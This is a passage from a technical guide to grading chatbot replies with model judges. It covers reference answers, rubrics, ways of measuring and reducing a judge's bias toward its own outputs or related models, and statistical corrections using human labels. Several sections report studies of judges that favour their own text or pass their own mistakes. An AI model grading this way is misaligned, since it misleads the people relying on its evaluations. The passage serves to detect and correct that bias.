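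Even when overriding the reference helps, it makes the score hard to interpret, because nobody can tell which items the judge graded against the reference and which against its own view. It would be better to have the judge record separately whether the reply agrees with the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. The grade depends only on agreement with the reference. A person checks the references that the judge flags as wrong, corrects them if necessary and regrades every model.

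### When one reference is too narrow

Everything so far assumes that a single reference can represent the right answer, which is reasonable for a refund period but not for a question with several valid answers. If customers can return shoes by post or at any branch, and the reference mentions only post, a strict judge will fail a chatbot that correctly sends someone to the nearest branch.

#### Several references

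The tester can store several references and give the reply its best mark against any of them:

score = the highest of s(reply, reference 1), s(reply, reference 2), and so on

Here *s* is the method used to compare a reply with one reference. The tester must state whether the references are alternatives or parts of one answer. If a customer asks for a way to return shoes, "by post" and "at a branch" are alternatives, but if the customer asks for all the options, the reply must include both.

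Extra references make grading fairer to correct replies that use different words, but they don't fix the scores of wrong replies that are marked too high. The reply with "60 day" already overlaps by 91% with the first reference, and adding more references cannot lower its best score. Extra references matter less with a model judge, which can usually recognise a paraphrase from one reference.

For some questions, giving the judge the evidence is better than giving it a list of answers. The judge in *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, relies on stored evidence from the relevant date rather than the benchmark's reference response. Similarly, a judge given a shop's returns policy could accept any correct reply, including one with a detail the reference left out, but it might misread a difficult clause.

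#### Rubrics

Some replies, such as an apology for a late parcel, can be worded in many acceptable ways. A rubric for the apology can require it to acknowledge the delay, give the new delivery date from the shop's records, and promise no compensation that the policy doesn't allow. These criteria fix the facts without prescribing the wording. A criterion such as "sounds sincere" leaves much more to the judge's discretion, so the tester should check those marks against human opinions.

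Good rubrics take a lot of work. *PRBench*, a test of professional reasoning in finance and law, has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, nearly 18 per task. Its makers recruited 182 qualified professionals to contribute. A tester who asks a model to write the criteria instead should treat them like any other model-written answer key. If the tested model writes them, it will probably leave out whatever it tends to overlook.

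A rubric doesn't always make a reference unnecessary, even in writing tasks. *RAVEL* (2026) tested whether a judge and human raters preferred the same text in pairs of model-written texts. It removed parts of the judge's instructions one at a time, including the rubric and a high-quality reference text, and found that the reference mattered most. Without it, the judge agreed with people on only 56% of the pairs when the task was to write a whole piece, not much better than chance.

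When the reference serves as an example of good writing, a reply can differ from it completely and still deserve full marks. The tester should tell the judge this. Otherwise the judge may mark down an original reply for being unlike the example, or reward a dull one for imitating it.

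## Testing whether a model judge favours its own outputs

When there is no fixed answer to grade against, part of the mark depends on the judge's opinion, and the judge may favour its own outputs. High marks alone don't prove bias, because those outputs may be better. To tell whether the judge is biased, the tester needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on it, such as a person's rating or the result of a program that checks answers.

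### Deserved and undeserved wins

Suppose the shop compares two chatbots, A and B, on 100 customer questions and uses the model behind A as the judge. For each question, the judge sees both replies without the chatbots' names and picks the better one. The returns staff then do the same with the policy in front of them.

| | Judge picks A's reply | Judge picks B's reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
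| Staff say A's reply is better | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Staff say B's reply is better | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge picked its own reply 70 times, but the staff also preferred A's reply in 60 cases. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as the difference between the two:

self-preference bias = share of pairs where the judge picks its own output − share where its own output is better

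Here the bias is 70% − 60%, or 10 percentage points. The judge gave A 16 wins it hadn't earned and denied it six it had earned, and the bias is the difference between the two. A judge that made 16 errors in each direction would have a bias of zero but would still be a poor judge.

For this reason, researchers often look only at cases where the judge's own output is worse. In the table, the judge picked its own worse reply in 16 of 40 cases, or 40%. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a judge that chose at random would pick its own reply 50% of the time without favouring it.

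### Do judges recognise their own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections that also contain human-written summaries. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written.

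GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and people 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. All three models favoured their own summaries. Human annotators also preferred GPT-4's summaries, choosing them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred them much more strongly.

When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. They averaged the results from both orders, and other pairwise tests of self-preference should do the same.

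The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both models were right more than 90% of the time. Their self-preference rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise their own summaries, and training on one news collection had the same effect on summaries from the other. Better writing doesn't explain the change, because the judges on average slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before training. Results from models trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging the length of a summary, fell on the same line.

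This is good evidence that recognition and preference are linked, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. The training and the preference test also both required a choice between two summaries, so the models may have learned to pick their own text whatever the question was.

### Comparing a judge's own mistakes with other models' mistakes

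A judge's own output is most likely to be the worse one on questions that are hard for the judge. The experiments with financial questions showed that judges also grade badly on questions they can't answer. A judge may therefore pick its own wrong answer because it can't grade the answers reliably, and it might have picked a wrong answer from any other model.

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge compared this stand-in with the same better answer as before. Since neither answer was now its own, it had nothing of its own to favour. The difference between the two rates is the part that self-preference could explain:

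excess = rate of picking its own worse output − rate of picking another model's worse output

In the shop's 40 cases, the judge picked its own bad replies over B's good ones 40% of the time. If it would also pick a third chatbot's bad replies over B's good ones 35% of the time, the excess would be only 5 points.

The researchers applied this check to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. This kind of confusion accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The table gives some examples.

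| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse output | Excess over stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The last row uses one of the news collections from the 2024 study of self-recognition. GPT-4 picked its own worse summary 47% of the time and other models' worse summaries about 70% of the time, which is the opposite of self-preference. But this result rests on only 104 cases, and GPT-5, a later model from the same family, judged which summaries were worse.

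The check also changes which judges look most biased. On coding tasks, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest rates of picking its own worse output, at 25.8%, but the highest excess, at 10.3 points.

One objection is that a judge may reject a stand-in's answer because the mistake is more obvious than its own. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and again using only models of similar ability. The conclusions held both times. But if a stand-in comes from the judge's own model family, the check also subtracts any preference the judge has for that family, so the excess may be too low.

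### Are more capable judges fairer?

Another approach is to compare only replies of equal quality. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every reply out of 10. The researchers treated two replies as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

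Each model then judged its own replies against equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted a firm choice only if the model picked the same reply both times. They also measured how often it firmly picked a particular reply when both came from other models, and subtracted this from the first rate:

self-preference = firm choices of its own reply − firm choices of a given reply by another model

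| Judge | Own reply | Another model's reply | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own replies, nine favoured other models' replies, and three were close to neutral. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. Thirteen models could pick the better of two clearly unequal replies at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four marked themselves down by more than 8, and only three fell in between. The quality of a model's own replies wasn't clearly related to its bias either. Roytburg and colleagues, however, found that larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the correction. Neither study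 supports choosing the strongest model and assuming that it will be fair.

A bias score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair either. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no measured bias, but its choice nearly always changed with the order of the replies. It firmly picked its own reply only 0.7% of the time, and other models' replies just as rarely. When one reply was clearly better, it did no better than guessing.

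The subtraction corrects for this kind of inconsistency, but not for a judge's general preferences. If a judge favours long replies from any model and also writes long replies, it will pick its own unusually often, and the method will count this as self-preference. The results also depend on which pairs GPT-5 and Gemini rate as equal. Their scores correlated at only 0.66, although human experts agreed with the division into equal and unequal pairs in 79.8% of a set of deliberately difficult cases.

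### When the judge is told who wrote the text

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), self-preference nearly vanished when the judges didn't know who had produced the work. The study removed writing style by having ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements, and all ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

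Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were left an average self-preference of 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that barely distinguished between selections reduced this to 0.003. Such judges give weak selections high marks, including their own, which can look like favouritism after the adjustment.

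The average bias is small, but judges differ. When the analysis let each judge have its own bias, the standard deviation of those biases was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the quality being scored. Some judges probably favoured their own outputs while others marked theirs down, as in the study of equal-quality replies. The result may also apply only to selections from a list, which give a judge much less to recognise than a page of its own prose.

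In a second experiment, the researchers told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, while its true origin made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

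Chae and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent effect on 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a common style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect on one of their news collections, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their name, even when the label was false.

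A tester can avoid much of this by removing model names from prompts, file names and any other information the judge receives. It is also safer to grade a reply in a new conversation, because if a chatbot grades its own reply in the same conversation, the record shows who wrote it.

### Judges that are related to the tested model

Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own outputs. To measure it, Li and colleagues trained copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on replies to 30,000 prompts. One copy of each learned from GPT-4o's replies, another from Gemini 1.5 Flash's and a third from Llama 3.3 70B's. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

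The measure compares the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from both teachers:

leakage for one student = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

The leakage score for a pair of students is the average of the two students' individual leakage figures. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% of the time when Gemini is. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points higher, so its leakage is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student also wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, so the score for the pair is 20%.

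The table shows the scores for Mistral students in the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over two sets of questions.

| How the judge is related to the student's teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher is a small model that learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

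The second row shows that the preference can survive an extra generation of training, which outsiders would find very hard to trace. The low figure in the last row may reflect less consistent judging rather than fairer judging, because the judges from a different series were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker.

Leakage doesn't appear between every pair of teachers. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Those two judges may prefer similar replies, in which case neither would favour its own student much. Leakage also depends on how the students are trained. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of replies instead of writing replies for the students to copy.

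The judges generally couldn't tell which outputs came from their own students. When GPT-4o had to pick its student's reply from two, it was right 52% of the time. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so their outputs differed in recognisable ways. A judge can evidently favour a familiar style without being able to identify its source, so self-recognition can't be the whole explanation.

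#### Families of models

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, looked for similar patterns in image captioning. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, and each model then graded all 54,000 captions. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers adjusted the average scores for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall.

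All 12 models gave their own captions relatively high marks. Four models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another, with positive results in nine of the 12 combinations. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models that reused parts of its training. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, with no publicly known connection that would explain it. The adjusted figures show which models a judge favours relative to others, but not by how many marks, and the difference could be very small.

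Giving the judges reference captions didn't reliably reduce their self-preference. On the adjusted scale, it fell from 1.08 to 0.55 for GPT-4o but rose from 1.84 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

#### Criteria that a program can check

Judges can be too lenient with their own mistakes even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, including instructions such as "no commas" and tests of computer code. They measured how often a judge passed outputs that had failed the program's check, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

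For the instructions, the 12 judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. For code, most were above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so its errors on other models' failed tests must have been very rare, and dividing by a tiny rate gives a large ratio. GPT-5's own failures are also likely to involve harder tests, the problem the stand-ins were designed to solve. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained after they controlled for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 doesn't include that correction.

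Self-preference can still matter in practice. On HealthBench, which tests models on medical conversations using criteria written by people, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

### Hiding or rewriting signs of authorship

Removing a model's name from an answer is easy, but the style may still reveal which model wrote it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in an answer with synonyms before the judge saw it. The test used reading-comprehension questions, and the results below cover cases where the judge's own answer was worse.

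| Judge | Picks the better answer, original wording | Picks the better answer, after replacing two words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |

Swapping words also made the judges worse at recognising their own answers, but they still failed to pick the better answer about two thirds of the time. The swaps don't alter the answer itself, and a model that misread the passage when answering will probably misread it again when judging.

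Rewriting whole replies has given mixed results. Li and colleagues had another model remove stylistic features from the students' replies while keeping the meaning. In the comparison between GPT and Gemini, this cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Between Llama and Gemini, the score fell only from 18.8% to 14.6% without the stylistic features and to 14.5% without the formatting. In a separate test with human verdicts, GPT-4 gave undeserved wins to its students more often than to their opponents, and paraphrasing widened that gap slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7 points.

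The rewriting model may correct an error or introduce one, so a tester should check a sample of the rewritten replies to make sure each still deserves the same mark as the original. Rewriting is also unsuitable when the test is meant to measure style.

#### Changing the judge's instructions

Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the judge compare the two replies separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choose the one that wins on most of these. This is meant to stop a familiar style from influencing everything at once. The method reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models with strong self-preference. The reduction for LongCat-Flash-Chat was 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less on average.

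Asking a judge to reason before its verdict is less dependable. In Li and colleagues' test with human verdicts, it reduced the gap from 17.8 to 15.6 points, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped some judges and made others worse, including several Qwen models. Changing only the prompt didn't help in Li and colleagues' test, where the gap was 18.3 points. The smallest gap in that test, 7.3 points, came from a statistical correction that used a separate set of examples to adjust the judge's scores.

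### Using a judge from another family

Using a judge from another model family is an obvious precaution, because such a judge can't be grading its own outputs or those of its close relatives. The evidence that it works is mostly indirect. In the leakage experiments, the bias was largest when the judge was the student's teacher and much smaller when the judge was only related to the teacher. This suggests that a more distantly related judge is less biased, but it doesn't show how much bias would remain with an unrelated one.

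A judge from a different company isn't necessarily independent of the tested model, which may have learned from the judge's outputs. Preferences can also arise between unexpected pairs, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which favour each other's outputs. Even a judge without this bias can make the same errors as the tested model.

Changing judges may also mean accepting a worse one. Suppose the shop's current judge is right 95% of the time but favours its own chatbot by 2 points, while an unrelated judge is right 75% of the time. If the chatbots are far apart in quality, the current judge will probably rank them more reliably. If they are only a point apart, neither judge is good enough, and the shop needs reference answers or more human grading.

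### Using a panel of judges

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. If five judges each give a score and one of them favours its own model by 10 points, averaging the scores cuts the bonus to 2 points. When every tested model has a judge on the panel, similar bonuses roughly cancel out in the ranking, but a tested model without its own judge is at a disadvantage.

Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote among five judges from different families. On instructions that a program could check, the panel was at least as accurate as its members and had less self-preference, although some remained. Including good judges did more to reduce the bias than choosing judges from different families.

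Koyama and colleagues replaced a single judge, GPT-4o, with a weighted panel of five models, which reduced the self-preference score from 1.08 to 0.15. Agreement with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.561 to 0.564 on one set of captions but fell from 0.615 to 0.590 on another. The researchers tried several panels and highlighted the one with the score closest to zero, so a new panel would probably do somewhat worse.

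Panels are much less useful against shared errors. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with this formula, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

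On the first of three sets of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a tester can only identify the best member by checking the judges against known answers, so a panel is still a reasonable choice when nobody has done that. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the first set, but they were still wrong on about 9% of them.

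A simple improvement is to ignore each judge's verdicts on its own outputs and on those of related models. Different judges then grade different models, which is unfair if some judges are stricter. The tester can correct for this by measuring each judge's strictness on outputs that all the unrelated judges have graded.

### How to test a group of judges

A tester can check for self-preference by having every judge grade every model's outputs on questions with known answers:

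1. Choose questions whose reference answers come from outside the tested models, such as the shop's returns policy. Collect a reply from each model.
2. Have a person or a program mark each reply right or wrong against the reference answer.
3. Have each judge grade every reply without seeing who wrote it. Use the same prompt as in the real evaluation, and include the reference answer only if the judge will normally have it.
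4. For each combination of judge and model, calculate the false-pass rate, which is the share of the model's wrong replies that the judge marks as right.

The table shows invented results for three unrelated models.

| Judge | A's wrong replies passed | B's wrong replies passed | C's wrong replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 25% | 15% |
| B | 12% | 22% | 12% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 20% |

Judge A passes 27% of its own wrong replies and an average of 20% of the others', a gap of 7 points. The gap for judge B is 10 points, and for judge C it is −5. B seems to be the most biased, but B's mistakes may just be more convincing. To check this, the tester calculates the same gap for the other judges, leaving out their marks for themselves:

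self-preference = judge's gap for its own replies − average gap that the other judges show for the same replies

Judge A passes B's wrong replies 10 points more often than C's, and judge C passes them 10 points more often than A's. B's gap for itself is also 10 points, so its self-preference is zero. For A's wrong replies, judge B shows a gap of 0 and judge C a gap of −10, for an average of −5. A's self-preference is therefore 7 − (−5), or 12 points, which makes it the only judge of the three that favours itself. (For judge C, the answer is again zero.)

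The models' wrong replies may come from different questions, and judges are less accurate on questions they find hard. The tester should therefore repeat the calculation for A using only questions that A and at least one other model got wrong. If A still passes its own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes on the same questions, confusion about the questions is less likely to explain the difference.

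The test needs many wrong replies, because with only 100, a measured false-pass rate of 27% could plausibly reflect a true rate from 19% to 36%. To get 300 wrong replies from a model that is right 85% of the time, the tester needs about 2,000 questions, or fewer if the questions are harder. The tester should also make the same table for correct replies that judges wrongly fail, since a judge can help its own model by being too strict with other models.

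The tester can use the same grades to check whether a panel of judges would help, by taking the majority verdict on each reply and recalculating the false-pass rates. If the panel passes each model's mistakes at a similar rate and still passes many of them, it has reduced the favouritism but not the errors the judges share.

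## Correcting a model judge's scores with human labels

A judge that passes some wrong replies can still produce a usable score, as long as the tester knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. To find out, people label a random sample of the outputs, and the tester compares their labels with the judge's. The tester can then use a few hundred human labels to correct a score based on thousands of the judge's labels.

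### A correction from two rates

Suppose the shop's chatbot has answered 2,200 questions. The returns staff pick 200 of the replies at random and grade them against the policy, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find 140 correct replies and 60 wrong ones. The judge passed 126 of the correct replies (90%) and 12 of the wrong ones (20%).

For the other 2,000 replies, the shop has only the judge's verdicts, and 69% of those are passes. Some of the passes went to correct replies and some to wrong ones:

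observed pass rate = accuracy × pass rate on correct answers + (1 − accuracy) × pass rate on wrong answers

Solving this for the accuracy gives the correction:

accuracy = (observed pass rate − pass rate on wrong answers) ÷ (pass rate on correct answers − pass rate on wrong answers)

In this example, the corrected score is (0.69 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.49 ÷ 0.70, or 70%. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

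The raw score was only one point off because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out at this level of accuracy. With the same judge, a chatbot that is right 40% of the time would score 48%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 83%. The judge scores weak models too high and strong ones too low, which shrinks the gap between these two chatbots from 50 points to 35.

The correction widens the gap again, but it also magnifies any errors. If a judge passes 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

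### Measuring the rates for each tested model

Suppose the judge passes 40% of wrong answers from its own model family, perhaps because it shares their mistakes or favours their style. A model of that family with a true accuracy of 70% gets a raw score of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. If the tester applies the general rate of 20%, the corrected score is (0.75 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70, or about 79%. This is further from the true accuracy than the raw score was, and it ranks the model above an unrelated one whose true accuracy is 75%. With the family's own rate of 40%, the corrected score is (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ 0.50 = 70%.

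*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger error in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the official answer key. The table shows what a tester would have concluded with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
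| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting with shared rates made a wrong result much worse and gave it an interval that looks conclusive. Separate rates avoided that false confidence, but the interval was too wide to use because the judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Its pass rates on the two differed by only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. Favouritism can't explain this, since a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Gemma, a model from its own family, behind Qwen.

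Checking that the judge's rates are similar for both models is sensible but doesn't make it safe to use the same rates for both. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the difference in the judge's performance was small enough to be due to chance. Correcting both models' scores with the same rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends that testers report both rates for every model, with their uncertainty, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor or its rates differ.

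### Prediction-powered inference

A second method skips the two rates and measures the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions from a machine-learning system. For a test score, the formula is:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the labelled sample

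In the shop's sample, the staff passed 140 of the 200 replies and the judge passed 138, so the average difference is +1 point. Adding this to the judge's 69% gives 70%. For the model from the judge's own family, the judge would pass 150 of the 200, so the difference would be −5 points and the correction would lower the judge's 75% to 70%.

The 95% confidence interval combines the uncertainty in the two averages:

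estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ number of labelled outputs + variance of the judge's grades ÷ number of unlabelled outputs)

With enough labels, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the average grade that people would have given to all such outputs. This holds however biased the judge is, because a bad judge only makes the interval wider. But the labelled and unlabelled outputs must come from the same source, and the judge must not have been tuned on the labelled sample. The interval also estimates the average human grade, so if the staff grade against a faulty reference answer, their errors will carry over into the estimate.

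A later version, called PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its grades correlate weakly with the human grades. In the extreme case, the judge gets no weight and the estimate is the human average. The table compares the methods for the shop's 200 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled replies, using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

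| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| Correction from the two rates | ±7.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±4.8 points |

The correction from the two rates does worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the 200 labels only to learn about the judge and discards the direct evidence that 70% of those replies were correct. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has smaller variance than this correction in large samples, and that no method does better than PPI++ for pass-or-fail grades.

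The older, two-rate correction has an advantage when the labelled outputs come from a different source than the outputs being scored. Suppose the staff labelled replies from version 1 of the chatbot, which was right half the time, and the shop now wants to score version 2. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is then biased, because the judge's average error depends on the share of replies that are correct. The two-rate correction stays accurate, provided that the judge treats correct and wrong replies from both versions the same way. Fiedler's results show that this condition can easily fail, so it is safer to label some outputs from every version.

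PPI++ did better than the other methods in Fiedler's biology test. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points when the true difference was 4.8. Three of its four intervals, one for each combination of two judges and two labelling budgets, did not contain the true difference. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality. But both judges led to nearly the same overestimate, so an unrepresentative labelled sample seems at least as likely a cause.

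### Why a judge can at most double the value of human labels

These methods would save the most work if an existing model could grade a new and better one. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that when the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no unbiased method can cut the required human labels by more than half, even with unlimited grades from the judge.

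The reason is that the judge's verdict leaves too much uncertainty about whether an output is correct. If the tested model's accuracy is *b*, the variance of its correctness on a random question is *b*(1 − *b*). After the judge's verdict, the tester can calculate the probability *r* that the output is correct, and the remaining variance is *r*(1 − *r*).

Someone who then guessed "correct" with probability *r* would be wrong 2*r*(1 − *r*) of the time. The remaining variance is therefore half of this guesser's error rate. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, the guesser's error rate is at least 1 − *b*, the same as the tested model's. So the share of the variance that remains is:

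remaining share ≥ ½(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*(1 − *b*) = 1 ÷ 2*b* ≥ ½

The number of labels needed for a given margin of error is proportional to the variance. Since at least half the variance remains, the tester needs at least half the labels.

The proof assumes pass-or-fail grades and a labelled sample chosen uniformly at random. It treats the judge as a black box, so it doesn't cover methods that use the content of each question to predict where the judge will fail. "Accurate" here means that the judge's verdicts on the tested model's outputs match the true grades at least half the time.

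A judge that is more accurate than the tested model can save more human labels, but often doesn't. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical limit on what each human label is worth rises from two labels without the judge to four. The shop's judge is right about 87% of the replies of a chatbot that is only 70% accurate, yet each human label is still worth at most 1.93 labels. For a chatbot that is 90% accurate, the same judge is right 89% of the time, and each label is worth at most 1.45.

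A judge's high agreement with people doesn't guarantee that it will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a chatbot was right 90% of the time, a judge that passed 90% of its replies at random would agree with the staff on 82% of them, and the judge's average score would be exactly right. But its verdicts wouldn't help tell which replies were correct, so the tester would need just as many labels as without the judge.

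#### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving on existing tests. On MMLU, they graded other models against the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The value of a label stayed below two, often well below, except when these judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with the majority verdict of human experts, and the value was below two for all six chatbots. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

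They also looked for ways around the limit. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, instead of a plain verdict, always helped. It raised the value slightly above two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Treating each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately also helped a little, but when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the value exceeded two in only six of them.

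These models are old, but the limit also applies to current ones because it depends only on how the judge compares with the tested model. The most promising exception is tasks where checking is much easier than answering, since even a weak model may judge these accurately.

### Assuming that the judge is not too bad

With few labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, therefore use the labelled sample to calculate a plausible range for each rate. They then find the accuracy, and the error rates within those ranges, that best fit all the data. The ranges narrow as the tester adds labels.

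This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, it reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variation, by up to about 9%, similar to the effect of collecting roughly 10% more labels. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and giving each group its own ranges reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best existing method.

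If a tester fixes the range in advance and gets it wrong, more data won't remove the bias. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags good outputs matters most, because nearly all the outputs are good. The method therefore suits a tester who can collect a few dozen labels and needs a reasonable estimate rather than a guarantee.

### Deciding whether a model is good enough

Sometimes the tester needs only a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the shop will launch a chatbot only if fewer than 10% of its replies are wrong. The judge flags 80% of wrong replies and 10% of correct ones, so it would flag 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of the replies from a chatbot exactly at the limit.

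Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set the cut-off far enough below this figure that a chatbot at or above the limit has only about a 5% chance of approval. The safety margin covers the uncertainty in the observed flags and in the judge's two rates:

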